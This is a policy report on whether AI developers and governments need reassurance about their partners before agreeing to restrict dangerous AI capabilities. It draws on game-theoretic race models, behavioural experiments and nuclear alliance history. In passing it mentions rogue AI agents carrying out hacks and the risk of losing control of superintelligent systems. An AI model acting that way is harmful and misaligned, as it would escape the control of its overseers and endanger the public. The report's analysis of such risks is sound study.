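# Reassuring allied AI developers and states before they agree to restrict dangerous capabilities

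## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

AI companies and governments often say that they would limit the most dangerous abilities of AI systems if others did the same, but that doing so alone would only put them behind. In 2026 the heads of several leading companies called for a slowdown in roughly these terms, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives who believed they could not safely slow the race on their own. Such statements reflect a general claim that companies and states will not join a restriction, or will not keep to it, unless someone first reassures them that their partners will comply and will not leave them weaker. A similar, older claim appears in the study of military alliances, where scholars have long asked what allies do when they doubt each other.

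Suppose a company finds that its new model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. Its managers would rather hold the model back, but they expect a competitor to release a similarly capable one within six months. If that happens, holding back will have given hospitals up to six extra months to prepare, but the company will have lost customers and perhaps its lead. The managers' decision depends a good deal on what they believe about the competitor.

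Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, has been close to this position. In April 2026 it disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company called the model too powerful for public release, as Tom's Hardware later recalled. It held the model back without waiting for other developers, but in June it attached conditions to a larger sacrifice. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that, if developers could check on one another, the company expects it would slow down or pause, provided that others at or near the front verifiably did so too. It adds that a pause by one company alone "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish much less.

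### The restrictions and the parties

In this report, dangerous capabilities are abilities of an AI system that could cause mass harm, such as giving serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or building its own successors faster than people can check them. A restriction is any limit that a developer or state accepts on building, training, releasing or sharing systems with these capabilities.

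Withholding a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, is one kind of restriction. Another is a limit on the rate of progress, such as the "speed limit" that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed for models that can develop improved versions of themselves. People in the industry use the word "pacing" for slowing the advance of AI without stopping it. A pause stops some of the work for a time. Nolan (2026) reported one such case in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Governments use export limits. In October 2022, the United States began to require licences for selling the most advanced AI chips to China.

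These measures differ greatly in how much they require of those who accept them. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible, followed by joint testing of models before release, a speed limit, and finally a full pause. He also argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. If he is right, a party would lose less from a partner's cheating under a speed limit than under a pause, so it should need less reassurance before agreeing to a speed limit.

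Five sorts of party have a stake in all this:

- Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the plainest cases.
- Developers behind them, such as Cohere in Canada. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, objected to Amodei's plan on the ground that a handful of powerful labs in one country would set the limits for everyone.
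- The governments that host frontier developers, above all the United States. Washington intervened twice within about five weeks to restrict or delay access to frontier models, by the account in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs have asked it to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- Allied governments without a frontier developer of their own. Canada and Japan are in this position: they would live with the results of an agreement among companies that they do not control.
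- Rival governments, chiefly China's. US labs and policymakers fear that a slowdown on their side alone would hand China the lead.

In this report, a partner is another company or state in one's own coalition, and a rival is one outside it. "Competitor" has its ordinary commercial meaning, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete for the same customers, would still be partners in a joint restriction.

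### What counts as reassurance

Reassurance means words or actions meant to convince a party that others will also restrain themselves and will not exploit its restraint. It has to cover both, because a competitor might keep its promise to train nothing larger for a year and still use its existing models to win over the other company's customers during that time.

Scholars of international relations have used "reassurance" loosely, and Knopf (2010), in *Security Assurances*, tried to distinguish its uses. Knopf reserves the word for persuading another state that one has no aggressive intentions toward it, as distinct from assuring an ally that one will defend it. Blankenship (2018), in *Promises under Pressure*, uses "reassurance" for the second of these, meaning acts by which a stronger state tries to convince an ally that it will help if the ally is attacked. AI agreements could call for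 either. A company asks its competitor to pledge not to harm it while it holds back, which Knopf would class as a negative assurance. A government with no frontier developer may care more about a positive assurance, a pledge of help if a rival outside the agreement pulls ahead.

Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with reassurance. Deterrence means threatening to punish someone if they take an unwanted step. Knopf notes, in discussing the strategist Thomas Schelling, that it also contains a promise, since "one more step and I shoot" works only on a person who believes that stopping will keep them safe. But deterrence is usually aimed at an adversary and meant to prevent an action, while the reassurance discussed here is meant to make a partner feel safe holding back. One act can both deter and reassure. If Washington threatened to cut off chips to any company that broke a limit,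 the threat would deter potential cheats and might well reassure the other companies.

Verification means checking that a party is doing what it promised. It is one of several means of reassurance, and it can have the opposite effect, since inspectors sometimes find cheating. Anthropic points out that even detecting a breach, a lower standard than verifying compliance, is much harder for AI than for other technologies, because companies can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo.

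Compensation is payment for a loss. It changes what a developer stands to lose without changing its opinion of its partners. For example, a government could pay a developer for the sales it gave up, and the developer might then agree to hold back while still expecting everyone else to cheat.

A conditional commitment is a promise that binds only if specified other parties make, or keep, the same promise. Anthropic's June statement resembles one, but the company wrote that it "expects" it would slow down, which is weaker than a promise.

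### Abandonment and entrapment

The terms for a partner's fears come largely from Snyder (1984), *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, which credits the two central ones, abandonment and entrapment, to a 1981 book by Michael Mandelbaum. Snyder, a political scientist, argued that a state with allies worries about both. He used abandonment, at least when discussing the years before 1914, to mean that an ally goes back on its specific obligation. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) defines entrapment as getting involved in an ally's conflict in which one has only a partial interest or none.

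Reducing one of these worries tends to increase the other. A state that backs its ally firmly makes abandonment less likely, but the ally may then feel free to start conflicts. Keeping its distance reduces the risk of being drawn into those conflicts, but may lead the ally to question whether the alliance is worth having. Weaker allies usually worry more about abandonment because they depend more on the other side. Peh and colleagues add that a weaker ally can have both fears at once, as Japan did in the late 1950s, when it relied on American protection but also feared that the US bases on its soil would draw it into a conflict with the Soviet Union or China.

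Perceived abandonment is the belief that a partner has failed or will fail to give expected support or to keep its side of a bargain. A government can act on that belief whether or not it is correct. *High, Dry and Allied* (Rubin, 2026) describes this belief among European members of NATO, who asked after Donald Trump returned to the presidency whether the United States would still defend them, even though it had not quit the treaty.

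The term "abandonment" also applies fairly directly to companies. One developer might quietly resume training after agreeing with another to pause, or a host government might exempt its favourite developer after promising to hold them all to the same limit. The term applies only if there was a bargain, or at least a well-founded expectation. A company that releases a powerful model while a competitor withholds one has not abandoned that competitor if it never gave reason to think it would wait.

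The incentives are worse than in a military alliance. An ally that stays out of a war avoids the fighting but seldom gains from its friend's defeat, whereas a developer that keeps training while its partners pause "could inherit the lead", in Anthropic's words. Snyder also thought the dilemma was more severe among several great powers than between two superpowers, and an industry with at least three developers near the front looks more like a system of several powers.

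The term "entrapment" needs more adapting, because companies do not drag each other into wars. Here it means being drawn by a partner into burdens or conflicts one did not choose. A small developer might agree to shared safety tests, then see large developers raise the standard to a level only they can afford. A state might join an ally's export limits against China and face Chinese retaliation in a dispute it did not start. The trade-off between abandonment and entrapment still applies, because an agreement that is hard to leave should reassure those who fear abandonment but will alarm those who fear being stuck with rules that others write.

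How often entrapment happens is disputed. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have identified no war in which the United States fought to defend an ally emboldened by a US commitment. Washington has still feared entrapment, and when it thought an ally risky, it tried to limit the danger by attaching conditions to the alliance.

### The argument in steps

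With these terms the claim can be set out as an argument.

1. Restraint is costly to a party if others do not match it.
2. Parties decide whether to restrain themselves by what they expect others to do.
3. Parties that expect their partners to abandon them refuse to join, hedge or leave.
4. Reassurance can change that expectation.
5. Therefore reassurance must come before agreement.

It is hard to deny that a party loses something by restraining itself alone, though how much it loses depends on the restriction. It is less clear whether the parties are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, each party prefers joint restraint but would rather race than be the only one holding back. Axios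 describes the labs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas Anthropic's account of its own preferences fits an assurance game. The difference matters because a developer in a true prisoner's dilemma would still race even if it were certain that the others would hold back.

Hedging means joining while keeping a way out, for instance by stockpiling chips during a pause. Blankenship's history of US alliances in the 1960s and 1970s gives some support to the idea that partners with doubts hedge. American officials saw reassurance as a way to keep allies from seeking nuclear weapons or warmer relations with Moscow. But Blankenship also found that the United States got substantial contributions from exposed allies, especially West Germany and South Korea, and that doubts about American reliability after Vietnam helped it do so. A frightened partner with no alternative may contribute more to preserve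 the relationship, which could be true of some small developers but not of Google DeepMind.

Whether reassurance can change a party's expectations depends on who gives it and who receives it. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) used a formal model to show that states can overcome mistrust through costly signals if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Knopf also distinguishes between states that act from insecurity and states that act from greed, and writes that assurances to greedy states "may be beside the point".

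The conclusion also goes further than the premises. Even if reassurance can change minds, it need not be the only thing that brings parties into an agreement. Compensation might also do so, as might a law that orders every developer in a country to stop. Such a law arguably works partly by reassuring each company that it binds the others, but if "reassurance" covers everything that makes restraint safer, the claim becomes true by definition and cannot be tested. Some of the most convincing reassurance may also come from the agreement itself, since inspections usually begin after the signing.

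### Three meanings of "precondition"

People who call reassurance a precondition may mean any of three things. On the strict reading, no party joins without it, so a single party that joins unreassured would refute the claim. On the threshold reading, some would join anyway, but fewer than the participation threshold, which is the number or share of parties that must join before an agreement takes effect. Anthropic gives no figure for a meaningful pause but asks that several well-funded labs, in more than one country, take part. On the weakest reading, more parties join, or they join sooner, if they are reassured. This is hardly a precondition in the ordinary sense, but it may be enough for a diplomat to think the effort worthwhile.

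Suppose there are five developers. One will join unasked, three will join only if reassured, and the fifth will never join. The strict reading is then false. If the restriction needs four members to work, the threshold reading is true, because only one developer would join without reassurance. If it needs only one, only the weakest reading is left. If it needs all five, as a ban on releasing some very dangerous capability might, it fails even though reassurance brings in three more members.

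Evidence that seems to favour one reading often fits another explanation too. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all labs to pause training for six months. It drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused. The explanation in Lawfare is that no lab could be confident the others would follow, which is what the strict reading predicts. But the labs would have behaved the same way if they had not wanted to pause at all.

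## When doubt about others keeps a willing party out

Reassurance could have persuaded only the labs that wanted to pause in 2023 but doubted that the others would. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to distinguish these labs from those that did not want to pause, and to work out how much trust a doubtful lab needs.

### How much trust is enough

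Suppose two developers must each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to hold back a dangerous capability or race to build it. The numbers below show how much one developer values each outcome, and the other has the same preferences.

| | Partner restrains | Partner races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

This developer has no wish to cheat. It would hold back if it knew its partner was holding back, because 4 is more than 3, and it would race if it knew its partner was racing, because 2 is more than 0. Let *p* be the developer's estimate of the probability that its partner will hold back. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3.

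A developer that is 60% sure of its partner will therefore race, even though it prefers joint restraint to any other outcome. The partner faces the same calculation, so a developer may also race because it suspects that the partner doubts it. Two well-meaning developers can both race for this reason, and reassuring only one of them may not help.

The threshold depends on what the developer loses by holding back when its partner races (2 − 0 = 2) and what it gains by holding back when its partner does too (4 − 3 = 1). The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, here 2/(2 + 1).

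Now suppose a government promises to help any developer that holds back alone, and this raises the payoff for lone restraint from 0 to 1. Restraint is now worth 1 + 3*p*, racing is still worth 2 + *p*, and the threshold falls to 1/2. The developer trusts its partner no more than before, but it now needs less trust to choose restraint.

If lone restraint is again worth 0 but the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first company to release such a model will take most of the market, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*. Restraint is worth 4*p*, which would equal that only if *p* reached 2, and a probability can't exceed 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so racing pays more however confident a party is that its partner will hold back. A fine that lowered the payoff for racing alone below 4 would do more good than any proof of the partner's restraint.

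Outsiders can't easily tell which game a developer is in. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma has a motive to say that it would stop if others did, since the others might believe it and stop. Kydd and others therefore look for signals that an insincere party would lose too much by sending.

Most restrictions on AI would need more than two parties, so a developer can be fairly confident in each partner and still not be confident enough that all of them will hold back. Suppose it has three partners, and restraint is worth 4 to it only if all three hold back. If any of them races, the developer's payoff is the same as when its partner raced in the two-party case. To choose restraint, it must then be at least two-thirds sure that all three will hold back. If it thinks they will decide independently, it must be about 87% sure of each, because 0.87 cubed is roughly 2/3. With five partners, the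 figure is 92%.

The developer needs less trust in its partners if their decisions depend on the same event. If all three would obey a law under consideration in Washington, the developer only has to be two-thirds sure that the law will pass. It also needs less trust if fewer partners have to take part. If any two of the three were enough, the developer would only have to be 61% sure of each.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

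*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of the race to build very powerful AI. Each competing team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI turns out well, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

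Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't mind who wins when *e* = 0, but a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster to them when *e* = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. When no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, every team chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or full safety if that fraction exceeds 1. With two fully hostile teams and a ceiling of 1, safety is 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the risk is 80%. In the two-team case, halving the enmity removes the risk. If the two hostile teams can see each other's capability, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a competitor close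 behind cuts its precautions.

Doubt about partners plays no part in these results. In equilibrium, each team correctly predicts how the others will behave and still cuts corners. Trust helps only by reducing enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggested doing this by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. This matches the second half of reassurance, the promise not to exploit a partner's restraint. The finding about capability is a warning for inspection designers, since an inspector who confirms that a company is keeping its promise may also reveal how close it is to the lead.

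In the model, a fully hostile team loses no more from a disaster than from coming second, so it has little to fear from gambling. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that governments would have far more to fear. They consider a race between the United States and China to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across almost all economically useful work. They start from the belief that motivates such a race, that ASI would give its owner a decisive military advantage.

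Katzke and Futerman argue that if both governments believe this, racing is dangerous even for the winner. The state that is behind will want to steal the leader's models or attack the project before it succeeds. Successful theft would erase the lead, while preventing theft would make an attack more likely. A system able to defeat every army would also probably have to improve so quickly that its makers had little time to test their controls. Even if they did control it, a handful of people would hold power over their own country as well as its enemies. A government that took these dangers seriously would rather nobody built ASI than build it first, which would put it in an assurance game.

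Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, read in the order that fits their text, are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for joint racing and 0 for restraining alone. Under the rule from the two-developer example, a government with these payoffs would restrain itself if it thought there was more than a 1/9 chance, or about 11%, that the other would too. They conclude that checks on compliance could be far from perfect and still support an agreement, and that political will is a bigger obstacle than technology.

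Another of their examples implies a much higher threshold. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance that it would lose control of an ASI it built. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares about its own survival will then build. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too. Katzke and Futerman reply that the added risks of war and domestic upheaval make building look much worse, and those risks do lower the threshold. If Washington put the total danger of its own project at 50%, it would need only 50% confidence in China. But whether a government needs 11% or 90% confidence depends on how dangerous it believes the race to be, which a payoff table cannot determine.

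The argument also does not apply to all the restrictions that companies now discuss. A company that releases a model with strong hacking abilities does not expect to start a war or lose control of the world by doing so. It therefore gains less from joint restraint and may be more tempted to cheat. Katzke and Futerman themselves think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian systems are hard to tell apart.

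### Four worlds for two states

Either view of the race can be right in the model that Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built. Two states each choose whether to race towards ASI or to pause. The result depends on four quantities:

- **The capability gap.** This is the lead that one state has in computing power, research and wealth. With no gap, each state has an even chance of winning if both make the same choice.
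- **The winner's advantage (*W*).** It runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the winner takes everything, and at lower values the loser shares in the benefits.
- **The cost of losing control (*C*).** Roussel and colleagues measure it against the value of a safe win. When the winner takes everything, a safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and a disaster −*C*. A cost of 2 then means that disaster is twice as far below defeat as victory is above it.
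- **Technological uncertainty (σ).** Nobody knows what it takes to build ASI, or whether anyone can. The more uncertainty there is, the less a lead or a burst of speed guarantees victory.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, while one that pauses and wins has no such risk. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Median forecasts for human extinction are closer to 5%.

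Racing also makes a state faster, and so more likely to win. If two states are equally capable and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1), a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. The state that pauses still has about an 18% chance, and someone wins even if both pause, so the model's moratorium is closer to careful pacing than to a halt.

Each state has two thresholds for the cost of disaster. Above the lower one, it prefers to pause if its rival pauses. Above the upper one, it would pause even if its rival raced. Writing *r* for the 15% risk and *L* for a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, the formulas are:

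Lower threshold: *C* = (*W*/*r*) × (1 − e^(−*r*/σ)) × *L* − 1

Upper threshold: *C* = ((1 − *r*)*W*/*r*) × (e^(*r*/σ) − 1) × *L* − 1

For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Which of four worlds the two states are in depends on where each one stands relative to its own thresholds.

| World | What the states do | What reassurance can do |
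|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Nothing, unless it changes what they stand to win or lose |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to; otherwise both race | Decides the outcome |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Very little, since neither state's choice turns on doubt |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Very little, since pausing already suits both |

Equal states are in the Trust world when the cost of disaster is between 1.6 and 8.9, but the trust they need falls sharply as that cost rises. At a cost of 2, each must be about 79% sure that the other will pause, compared with 31% at a cost of 4 and 3% at a cost of 8. A weak assurance may therefore be enough for two governments that agree disaster would be terrible, while governments that think it would be merely bad will want a much stronger one.

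Promising to share the benefits can help secure an agreement as much as promising to comply. If the winner's advantage drops from 1 to 0.7, states that face a disaster cost of 2 need to be only 42% sure of each other instead of 79%. Agreement should therefore be easier among partners than among rivals, since Canada presumably has less to fear from an American lead than China does. But Roussel and colleagues modelled superpowers and did not estimate the winner's advantage for anyone.

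The Trust world also requires the two states to be closely matched. With the same settings, it disappears once the leader would win more than about 79% of contests in which both states made the same choice. If one state has a lead of 0.2, enough to win 88% of those contests, Subversion covers every disaster cost from about 1.35 to 3.56. In that range the leader will pause whatever happens. The laggard sees that pause as a chance to catch up and does not fear abandonment, so telling it again that the leader will keep its word does not help. Sharing the benefits might help, because a winner's advantage of 0.7 would lower the laggard's threshold for pausing from 3.56 to about 2.2.

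More uncertainty about the technology makes pausing easier. At σ = 0.2, the thresholds for equal states fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, so these states will pause with less fear of disaster, and trust matters over a much narrower range. Lowering the assumed risk of losing control from 15% to 5% puts the thresholds at about 2.9 and 5.2, so states that worry less about losing control must fear a worse disaster before reassurance can make a difference.

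Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing. They cite polls, the 2023 letter, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks that November, and the safety institutes that several governments then founded. This is weak evidence about where any real government stands in relation to a threshold, because a government can easily sign a declaration or open an institute while still preferring a risky victory to a safe defeat. Two of the seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence.

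Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes simplifying assumptions. Each state decides once and acts as a single decision-maker, both consider disaster equally bad, and the race ends with the first ASI. They expect that adding states would shrink the range in which pausing makes sense. The assumption that states consider disaster equally bad probably matters most for a coalition, because a government that is terrified of losing control may have partners that are not.

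### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which real people, rather than the calculating players assumed in models, played a small race. Of the 471 participants recruited online, 340 finished. Each received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5. Participants played in anonymous pairs, each acting as a company, and both chose Safe or Unsafe development simultaneously in every round.

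A player moved forward one step by choosing Safe and one and a half by choosing Unsafe. Each player earned 1 unit for the round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

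A player who won the race could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The probability of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices the winner had made. For a player who had always chosen Unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general taste for risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups.

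The opponent's previous move mattered more. The odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent played Unsafe as after the opponent played Safe. This estimate comes from an unplanned analysis and does not establish cause, because each move also reflects everything that happened earlier in the race. In the planned regression, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the link is weaker and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

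The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, and that result is significant only if the analysis also accounts for first-round choices.

Another problem with treating the experiment as a test of trust is that complete trust in the opponent gave a player a reason to cheat, unless the player feared retaliation. In a nine-round race, the average length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. A player who makes a single Unsafe move while the opponent stays Safe wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that player runs only a 10% risk of a setback and so can expect about 99 units. The participants therefore faced something closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to an assurance game. Many still answered Safe with Safe, which suggests that money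 was not their only motive.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same game with seven language models, each playing against itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. The share for humans was 56%. Individual people varied widely, while most models kept to a narrow range of behaviour.

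The models also differed in how they reacted to an opponent. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each move and measured how much each piece of information contributed to the predictions. The opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for humans and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano. Instructions could outweigh these differences. Changing the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very fond of risk raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

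It is also unclear how well such models follow the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. A government that rehearsed a negotiation with language models could get almost any answer about whether reassurance works, depending on the model and the prompt. The results are not evidence of how Anthropic, Google or OpenAI would behave, although those companies made the seven models.

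### People who cooperate if others do

Economists have studied this kind of matching for decades with public-goods games. Each player receives some money and can keep it or pay it into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally. In cash terms the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because the group earns most if everyone pays in but each player earns most by keeping the money.

*Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) asked players how much they would give to a shared pool for each average amount the others might give. About half were conditional cooperators, who would give more if the others gave more. About a third would give nothing, no matter what the others did. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 replications, totaling more than 7,000 observations, and found much the same pattern.

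The conditional cooperators care about more than money, so what would be a prisoner's dilemma in money becomes something like an assurance game. Reassurance can persuade them to cooperate, but it can't persuade the free riders, whose number matters when an agreement needs everyone. If a third of possible partners were free riders, three partners picked at random would include no free riders only 30% of the time. A developer that needed to be two-thirds sure of all three would rightly stay out.

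AI developers know each other far better than strangers in a laboratory experiment do. Smith (2010), in *Group Composition and Conditional Cooperation*, found that familiarity helps. After a team-building exercise, players matched the contributions they expected from others more closely when those others were on their own team. If companies and states behave similarly, the same reassurance should have more effect between partners than between rivals.

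Companies and states also decide as groups, and the evidence on groups is mixed. In *Teams contribute more and punish less* (2016), teams of three gave more than individuals when nobody could punish. Kamei and Tabero (2022), in *The Individual-Team Discontinuity Effect on Institutional Choices*, found that teams sustained cooperation better than individuals when they could use sanctions. But in other experiments, groups that had to agree unanimously gave less than individuals, and pairs that met new opponents every round soon stopped giving much. A company's board deals with the same few competitors for years, which should favour cooperation. But it also answers to investors, who may not want to wait for a partner to prove itself.

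The percentages should not be expected to hold for AI developers or states, because the stakes are so different. Someone who risks £2 on a stranger's good faith may not risk a company's lead, let alone a country's security. In the race experiment, a setback hurt only the winner, but a dangerous AI system could harm people who had no part in the decision. Developers have more reason to hold back than the players did if they take that harm seriously, and less if they ignore it.

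The biggest difference between these experiments and AI development is probably visibility. Players in the race saw their opponent's move after every round, and those in the 2001 experiment could say what they would do for each level of giving. A developer may never learn whether a competitor has secretly continued a training run. The experiments also measured how people respond to what others do, or to a stated amount that others might give. None compared players who were given a reassurance with players who weren't. Fernández Domingos and Han say future versions of their race should test commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns, among other things.

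## What arms control shows about allies who fear abandonment

The history of nuclear alliances offers the closest thing to a comparison between parties who received a reassurance and parties who did not, which the laboratory experiments lack. Since the 1950s, the United States has promised to defend more than two dozen countries while discouraging most of them from building nuclear weapons. Several of these countries came to doubt the promise, and declassified letters and telegrams record how they responded.

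These allies faced restrictions under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any. They could still hedge by building enrichment plants, which concentrate uranium, or reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel. Both kinds of plant can supply material for bombs as well as fuel for power stations.

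*Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018) uses archival records to study three American allies and reviews five other cases more briefly. It argues that allies judge a security guarantee largely by the troops behind it. In this account, a large withdrawal that allies did not agree to makes them look for alternatives, and their protector then finds it hard to stop them.

### West Germany signs late

In 1954 West Germany promised not to build nuclear weapons on its own territory. In July 1956 the *New York Times* reported that America's top military officer wanted to cut the US Army by a third. President Eisenhower had decided against taking divisions out of Europe, and no major withdrawal followed. But the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, wrote to Washington that Europe was "losing confidence in the reliability of the United States", and that autumn he predicted that American troops would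 be gone within four years. Acting on that expectation, his government soon joined France and Italy in a short-lived project to develop nuclear weapons.

Over the next decade, Washington tried both reassurance and threats. When President Kennedy asked whether the 1954 promise still held, Adenauer said it did, as long as "circumstances remain unchanged". Kennedy once threatened in private to consider "hauling out" US forces if West Germany broke its word, according to History News Network's *Documents show that JFK was worried that Germany might build nukes*.

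The most ambitious proposal for reassuring allies was the Multilateral Force, a NATO nuclear force with crews from several countries. West Germany wanted it because it would tie American nuclear weapons to the defence of Europe. Britain and France would not support it, and the Soviet Union came to reject any non-proliferation treaty that allowed it. The United States dropped the plan and instead offered West Germany a seat on NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where allies could discuss nuclear policy but not decide it.

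Money also complicated American efforts to reassure West Germany. Keeping six American divisions there drained dollars and gold from the United States, which wanted West Germany to offset the loss by buying American arms. In October 1963 Secretary of State Dean Rusk publicly promised that the divisions would stay as long as they were needed. The day before, he had privately told the West German defence minister that this depended on the payments. The pressure led to a $1.14 billion agreement in 1964, but West Germany paid only $267 million in the first year.

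Documents at the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that by 1966 American intelligence thought West Germany could make enough material for a bomb within two years. West German conservatives feared that signing the NPT would leave the country "defenseless" against Moscow. *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?* (Payne, 2026) recounts that Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister, led the opposition and feared that Germany would be "boxed in". In *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), a briefing paper later published by the Archive, American officials attributed the objections to a reluctance to give up nuclear arms for good without any progress towards reunifying the country. If they were right, West Germany was holding out for progress on reunification as well as for safety.

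Washington and Moscow conceded a 25-year term for the treaty instead of an indefinite one, and they let European inspectors check West German plants, which eased fears of industrial spying. Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger still did not sign. Willy Brandt, who replaced him after the September 1969 election, signed on 28 November. Brandt wanted better relations with Eastern Europe, where governments saw the treaty as a test of his sincerity. Lanoszka notes that Brandt also had doubts about American guarantees, and that one American document credited the progress to an "absence of pressure".

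Reassurance did affect West Germany's terms for joining the treaty. At the signing ceremony, the American secretary of state reaffirmed the guarantee to West Germany, according to the State Department's *FRG and Swiss NPT Signatures* (1969). A West German declaration on the treaty, reprinted in IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020), states the understanding that NATO "or an equivalent security system" would go on protecting the country. But Kiesinger and Brandt had much the same American guarantee, and only Brandt signed. Brandt had doubts but signed because he had another reason to join, which counts against the strict reading of "precondition".

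### South Korea starts a weapons programme

In August 1969 President Nixon told Park Chung-hee, South Korea's military ruler, that the United States would not reduce its commitments in the Pacific. Park had sent about 50,000 soldiers to fight beside the Americans in Vietnam and believed that this protected him from cuts to the American force in South Korea. The following year Nixon announced the withdrawal of one of the two American divisions there, which reduced the force from about 61,000 to 40,000.

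Park protested for months. In August 1970 US Vice President Spiro Agnew made matters worse by telling reporters in Seoul that all the troops would be gone within five years. Around that time Park's government set up two agencies to look into building nuclear weapons, and by 1972 it had a weapons programme. It later signed contracts for a French reprocessing design and sought a Canadian reactor well suited to making plutonium.

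The timing helps to separate Park's fear of North Korea from his doubt about the United States. In January 1968 North Korean commandos tried to kill him at his residence, and he was furious when Washington refused to promise retaliation for any further raid. Yet he did not start a nuclear programme then. The number of American nuclear weapons in South Korea also stayed the same while a third of the American troops left. Lanoszka has no direct evidence for his conclusion that the troop cut caused the programme, but some Pentagon officials drew the same conclusion at the time.

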